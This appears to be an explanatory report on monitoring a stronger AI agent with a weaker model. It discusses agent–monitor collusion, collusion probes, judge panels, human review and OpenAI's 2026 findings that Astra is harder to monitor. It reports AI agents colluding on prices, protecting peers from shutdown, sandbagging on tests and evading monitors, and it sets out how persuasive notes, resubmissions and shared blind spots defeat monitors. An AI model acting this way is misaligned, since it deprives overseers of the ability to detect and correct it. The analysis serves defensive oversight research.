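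*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market of this kind, in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to collude without explicit agreement, even when instructed not to. The researchers could also make them very collusive or very competitive without another model detecting the difference in their written reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also argues that collusion between pricing agents can't be detected from their reasoning. A company that reads its monitor's reasoning for signs of disloyalty could have the same difficulty.

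The pricing evidence doesn't suggest that a monitor would collude more readily with a copy of itself than with a different model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that pairs of the same model don't collude more strongly because of their likeness, and that mixing different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. However, all sellers profit from high prices, while an agent and its monitor have no such shared incentive unless they happen to have the same aim.

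For a monitor, the equivalent of the competitive price would be the share of planted faults it catches in scripts by unrelated authors. If it catches 80% of the faults in those scripts but only 60% of the same faults in the agent's scripts, it is treating the agent differently for some reason. A blind spot would lower both figures equally, so this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### Looking for collusion inside the model

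Researchers have also tried to detect collusion with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity as it writes. Early results looked nearly perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that the probes had mostly detected something other than collusion.

In Mohsin and Rahman's main test, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence didn't support. In earlier tests, every agent with such instructions had colluded, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. They added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The scores below give the chance that a probe rates a random colluder above a random non-colluder, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

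| What the probe had to separate | Score |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, with a previously published probe | 0.46 |
| Colluders from refusers, with the best new probe | 1.00 |
| The same, after removing the instructions from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to collude from those that freely refused, instructions removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them from honest agents | 0.995 |

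A monitor that colluded without being told to would have no instructions for a probe to find, so the 0.73 result is probably the best guide to how well a probe would detect it. In that test, a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest cases caught 45% of the attempts. If those rates applied to 10,000 verdicts a week, five of them collusive, the company would get about 100 false alarms and catch about two of the five.

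The score of 0.995 is more encouraging because it also involved no instructions. But training had changed the colluders' parameters, so the probe may have detected some other trace of that training. Reading what the agents said would not have been enough, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote.

### An older monitor or a copy of the agent

A company choosing a monitor has to weigh the risk that it will collude with the agent against the risk that it will make honest mistakes. A copy of the agent can understand whatever the agent writes, but it also has any aim the agent acquired in training. An older, weaker model is less likely to share that aim, but it misses more and may be easier to persuade.

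Suppose an older monitor misses 40% of bad scripts, including those the agent persuades it to pass, and a copy of the agent misses 10% when it doesn't collude. If the agent makes only accidental mistakes, the copy is the better monitor. If the agent is sabotaging scripts on purpose, the copy may collude with it. Let c be the chance that the copy colludes on a given bad script. It then misses c + 0.1(1 − c) of them, which reaches 40% when c is one third. Above that, the older monitor is safer. A copy therefore looks best in everyday use, when most faults are accidental, and is least dependable against deliberate sabotage, which is the risk that led the company to distrust its agent. Nobody has measured c for a real agent and its copy.

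Whether a copy of the agent would collude with it depends largely on the agent's goal. If the goal is to get flawed backups into the company's systems, a copy with the same goal has strong reason to approve the script. If the goal is only a high score for itself, a copy rewarded for finding faults could be its rival, and supporters of debate rely on that rivalry. Some of the OpenAI agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help the others, which makes the rivalry look less certain.

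A weak monitor isn't necessarily honest either. In the replication of the shutdown experiments, which tested Qwen models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, smaller models generally protected their peers more than larger ones did, though the trend wasn't steady. Raising another model's grade takes no planning, so an old model could do it even if it is too limited to plan elaborate sabotage. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity generally influenced smaller judges more.

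A weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from specially trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The larger models improved more on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes. The researchers' estimates of the best achievable accuracy imply that the smaller models were right on about 3% of questions that the larger ones still got wrong after training on the true answers. A company that has to use a weaker monitor therefore has a reason to prefer one from a different model family, which may have learned in training that restore tests matter.

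## What this means for schemes that pair unequal models

A company that uses a weaker model to monitor a stronger agent can try to make the monitor harder to sway, or limit the damage if the monitor is swayed. Both are worth doing. How much each helps depends on how often the agent persuades the monitor and on whether its successes happen one at a time or all at once.

### One bad script or three

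As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent can do serious damage only if it gets three bad scripts past its monitor: one that removes the restore test, one that stops the nightly backup and one that silences the alarm. The monitor catches 80% of bad scripts when nobody argues with it. If its misses are independent, all three scripts get through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

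Now the agent attaches a note to each script, and because of the notes, the monitor drops 40% of its correct objections. It keeps the other 60%, so it catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of bad scripts and misses 52%. If each note succeeds or fails independently, all three scripts get past the monitor 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 = 14% of the time.

But perhaps this monitor accepts either everything this agent tells it or nothing, with a 40% chance that it accepts everything. All three scripts would then escape whenever it accepts everything and 0.8% of the time otherwise, so the total chance is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.008, or about 40%.

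| Number of bad scripts that all have to escape | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody argues with the monitor | 20% | 0.8% | almost never |
| Each note works or fails separately | 52% | 14% | 0.1% |
| The monitor accepts every note or none | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The correlation between a monitor's failures matters as much as their rate. The monitors in the lower two rows both start from 52%, so a test that reports only the share of swayed verdicts would give them the same score, even though one is almost certain to stop a long campaign of sabotage and the other has a 40% chance of missing all of it.

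Real monitors probably fall between the two. The 40% is invented, though the most capable agent had a similar success rate, 43%, in the one direct test on safety monitors. The 0.8% is optimistic, because a monitor that doesn't know why restore tests matter will miss every script that removes one.

### What the monitor reads

The simplest defence against a persuasive note is to keep it from the monitor. If the monitor reads only the script and the commands the agent ran, the agent has fewer ways to sway it, though the agent can still use the comments and names it chose in the script. This restriction also keeps honest explanations from the monitor, and it may exclude the reasoning text in which the agent plans its work.

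OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a newer comparison that is closely relevant to unequal pairs, because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored the stronger Astra. The word "trusted" doesn't fit Sol well, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on it. In different versions of the test, the monitor read Astra's reasoning, its actions, or everything.

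When nobody had told Astra to hide anything, monitors that could read its reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. Seeing the actions mattered much more when OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in secret. Monitors that saw only the reasoning then missed far more than those that also saw the actions, and a specialised monitor that read everything missed almost nothing. But OpenAI had tuned that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so a company whose reviewers can read 50 cases a week could not run it that way.

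A monitor can tell from an agent's actions that the restore test is gone, whatever the agent wrote about it, but not whether an agent that did poor work on a safety project was unable or unwilling to do better. OpenAI thinks reasoning text helps most in cases of the second kind.

An agent writes its note for a reader, but it writes its reasoning mainly to get the job done, so the reasoning is better evidence as long as the agent can't easily shape it. OpenAI measures how well models can shape their reasoning by giving them arbitrary instructions about it, such as to use only lowercase letters. In passages of roughly 550 to 950 words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can follow such instructions could also write its reasoning for the monitor, which would make the reasoning no better as evidence than the note. In one example from OpenAI's sabotage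 tests, a monitor that could read everything passed a harmful action partly because of how Astra had presented it.

A company could have the monitor score the actions first and then the full record, and keep the higher score. The agent's words could then raise suspicion but never lower it. However, the monitor would have to read everything twice, and honest notes could no longer clear up false alarms. Suppose 80 good scripts out of 1,000 look suspicious from their actions alone, and honest explanations would have cleared 50 of them. Those 50 would now go to human reviewers and use up their whole week's capacity. It might make sense to apply the rule only to scripts that touch backups or security.

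### Adding a critic and limiting the argument

A critic can contradict the note that the monitor reads. This helps only if the critic assesses scripts better than the monitor does and the monitor checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The company also has to pay to run another strong model on every script, and it may not trust that model either.

The correlation problem also applies to critics. Take the monitor that has a 40% chance of accepting every note, and suppose a critic can get it to reject a script half the time. If the critic succeeds or fails independently on each script, the chance that all three escape drops from 40% to about 5%. If the critic is instead a copy of the agent that is equally likely to oppose it every time or side with it every time, the chance drops only to about 20%, even though the critic still succeeds on half the scripts on average.

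Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. So a company that upgrades its agent probably has to upgrade the critic at the same time. That keeps the two models evenly matched, but the critic never builds up the track record that made the old monitor trustworthy.

Limiting how much the agent may say has a smaller downside. The strongest speakers made most of their gains in later rounds, a single critique helped about as much as a full exchange, and debate training went wrong until researchers capped the number of words the critic could use. The number of attempts may matter more than the number of words. If each new explanation had a 10% chance of swaying the monitor, an agent that could submit a script ten times would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A company could count the resubmissions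 and send the third one to a person.

A limit of this kind should apply to the agent's arguments but not to the record of its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when a model wrote longer reasoning, and much of the decline in their performance from Sol to Astra came from Astra writing less. Short limits also penalise honest agents with complicated reasons. A very weak judge may need a longer exchange, so no single limit will suit every monitor.

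### Testing the pair before it goes to work

Since the outcome often depends on which two models are paired, a company could test its own agent against its own monitor before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit of a critic and its judge. Recchia and colleagues want developers to check how well an oversight scheme withstands the evaluator's biases, how it performs as problems get harder and models get stronger, and whether it beats deferring to the model. Deferring is nearly always right on ordinary traffic, so the company would have to plant many more bad scripts than it expects to encounter for that last comparison to be useful.

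If a monitor resists an agent in 59 tests out of 59, that is reasonable evidence that the agent sways it less than 5% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, the monitor would have about a 5% chance of resisting every time (0.95^59). Equally strong evidence for a rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. Testing twelve pairs of agent and monitor would take about 700 tests for the 5% threshold and 3,600 for the 1% threshold. Each test needs a bad script that the monitor would otherwise have caught.

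The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. Fifty-nine notes about one backup script would mostly test whether the monitor can be swayed about backups. Tests covering many kinds of fault would also show whether the swayed verdicts cluster, which is the difference between the lower two rows of the table above.

More tests can't solve the problem of an agent that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could do badly on some tests on purpose without its monitors reliably noticing. Such an agent could seem unpersuasive in testing and still sway its monitor in real use. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI partly gets around this by telling the model to evade the monitor, but this measures the model's ability only if it cooperates, and a model trying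 to hide its ability might not.

### Upgrading the monitor

A better monitor sounds like the natural answer, but the illustrative numbers show that it matters what the monitor is better at.

| Change to the monitor | All three scripts escape, if each note works separately | All three escape, if it accepts every note or none |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 40% |
| Catches 90% of bad scripts instead of 80% | 10% | 40% |
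| Gives up 20% of its correct objections instead of 40% | 5% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, the bottom row means that the chance of a gullible monitor falls from 40% to 20%. Halving the share of faults that the monitor fails to notice does little, because it later abandons so many of its objections. A company that chooses its new monitor by coding benchmarks could get the improvement in the middle row while believing it had got the one in the bottom row. Newer models have sometimes been easier to sway than the ones they replaced, though training on both misleading and valid arguments has helped.

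Extra argument can't fully replace a monitor's skill. When Kenton and colleagues gave their weakened judge an additional reply to read, its reliability fell during training about as fast as that of the stronger judge with a critic, but from a lower starting level. A monitor as strong as the agent would probably be a copy of it or a closely related model, which brings a risk of collusion.

### Panels of judges

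A company could use several monitors in case one accepts everything the agent says. If two monitors each have an independent 40% chance of being gullible, and either one can stop a script, the chance that all three bad scripts get through falls from 40% to about 16%. If both monitors are gullible about the same things, the chance stays at 40%.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, makes the theoretical case for juries in debate. If a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can exploit them by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but if the jurors share a bias, adding up their votes can make the error worse.

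A jury can be more accurate than a single juror on some questions and less accurate on others. For example, suppose that jurors judge independently and the majority decides. Each juror is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 40% of the time on questions where the jurors share a bias.

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
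| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

A larger jury does better on ordinary questions but worse on the others. An agent that can choose what to argue about will choose a question on which a larger jury does worse.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges in the same 2026 experiments on obscure scientific claims. They again assigned each judge a true or false belief, always splitting the panel two to one or four to three. The judges read a debate and answered, and in some versions they then discussed the question over three rounds. The uniform panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the diverse ones mixed five models and had judges with different assigned personal backgrounds.

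| Panel | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% | yes |
| Seven uniform judges | 50.9% | 48.1% | no |
| Three uniform judges who had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% | yes |

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy went from 53.8% to 56.3% for uniform panels that voted without discussion, and from 63.1% to 64.3% for diverse panels that talked first.

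The design explains much of this. Half of the panels had a majority that started from the false belief, and reading the debate pushed judges further towards whatever they already believed. Counting votes therefore mostly returned the belief that the researchers had given to the majority, and a four-to-three majority does that as well as a two-to-one majority. The experiment tests shared error, the case Voudouris warns about. It provides little evidence about how a panel with unrelated errors would do.

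The results for outnumbered judges matter more for monitoring. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges gave way 54% of the time. Without forced agreement, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, more often than those with the false belief switched to the correct one (17.7%). Diverse panels of seven reversed this pattern, with 11.1% abandoning a correct answer and 27.8% switching to one.

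Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary. The diverse panels differed in both models and personal backgrounds, so either could have produced the benefit, and nobody tested a diverse panel that voted without discussion. In the uniform panels, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant once the researchers controlled for everyone's confidence. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, but a real agent could look for the claim that its panel handles worst.

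Reading a debate raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 43.1% to 62.5% when they decided by majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when the votes of more confident members counted for more. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after).

A company with several monitors should probably have them judge separately and act if even one objects. If the monitors confer first, the two that believed the agent's note may persuade the one that noticed the missing restore test. Acting on a single objection does produce more false alarms. If each of three monitors wrongly flags 2% of good scripts, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1,000 good scripts will produce about 59 false alarms, compared with 20 from one monitor.

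### Passing disagreements to people

If one monitor objects and another doesn't, or a monitor's score falls sharply once it reads the note, the agent may have persuaded a monitor. Sending those cases to human reviewers uses their limited time where it is most likely to matter. This method finds nothing when the agent sways every monitor, so reviewers should also check some scripts that nobody flagged. Checking 10 random scripts out of 1,000 gives only a 1% chance of finding a particular bad one. With that check every week, an agent that slips in one bad script a week would have about a 41% chance of being caught over a year.

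Reviewers can be swayed too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. It also cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later estimates towards it. A reviewer who first sees the monitor's score of 2 may check the script less carefully. Showing the script before the score and the note would be safer, but it would slow reviews.

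A reviewer's confidence gives some indication of which verdicts need a second look. Carro and colleagues found that people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

Someone also has to decide what happens while a flagged case waits for review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, a backlog of reviews stops work instead of letting it through. The rule doesn't protect against an action that the stronger model has persuaded the monitor not to flag.

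### What OpenAI reported about its monitoring in 2026

OpenAI expanded its monitoring quickly during the summer, partly in response to failures. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access to a limited group. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it extended its monitors' coverage and tested its research environments.

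When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to every external use in which the model can operate tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Inside the company, a similar system covers Astra's training runs and evaluations and can page people who are able to stop the work. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own good behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. A trusted monitor has a larger role in most of the schemes researchers study, where the developer assumes that the agent might be hostile.

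The same documents report that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning contains less incriminating information, and even monitors that read everything generally did worse on it in tests where nobody had told it to hide. Monitors limited to its actions, however, did somewhat better than they had on Sol. In some sabotage tests, Astra avoided the highest alert level in OpenAI's working system, the one that pages the security team. In another test, just having the information that a monitor was reading its reasoning made Astra harder to catch.

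AISI found in tests, which OpenAI includes in the system card, that without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing anything down. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

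OpenAI offers several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors, and it found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a monitor raised the flags. If monitors miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, that could explain some of the difference, but the replay can't show how much.

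If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has committed not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, and it planned to explain its approach further in the following months. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an outside commentary on the system card, says the chances are "very high" that in a year this kind of monitoring won't be able to do its present job. OpenAI's own trend gives this forecast some support.

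Most of the decline concerns what Astra reveals, so it is closer to hidden evidence than to persuasion. But the two are connected, because when the reasoning is short or missing, the monitor has to rely more on the agent's actions and on whatever the agent chooses to say about them. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. An agent couldn't argue with such a monitor in the ordinary way, but the probes researchers have built to detect collusion still miss many cases when nobody has instructed the models to collude.
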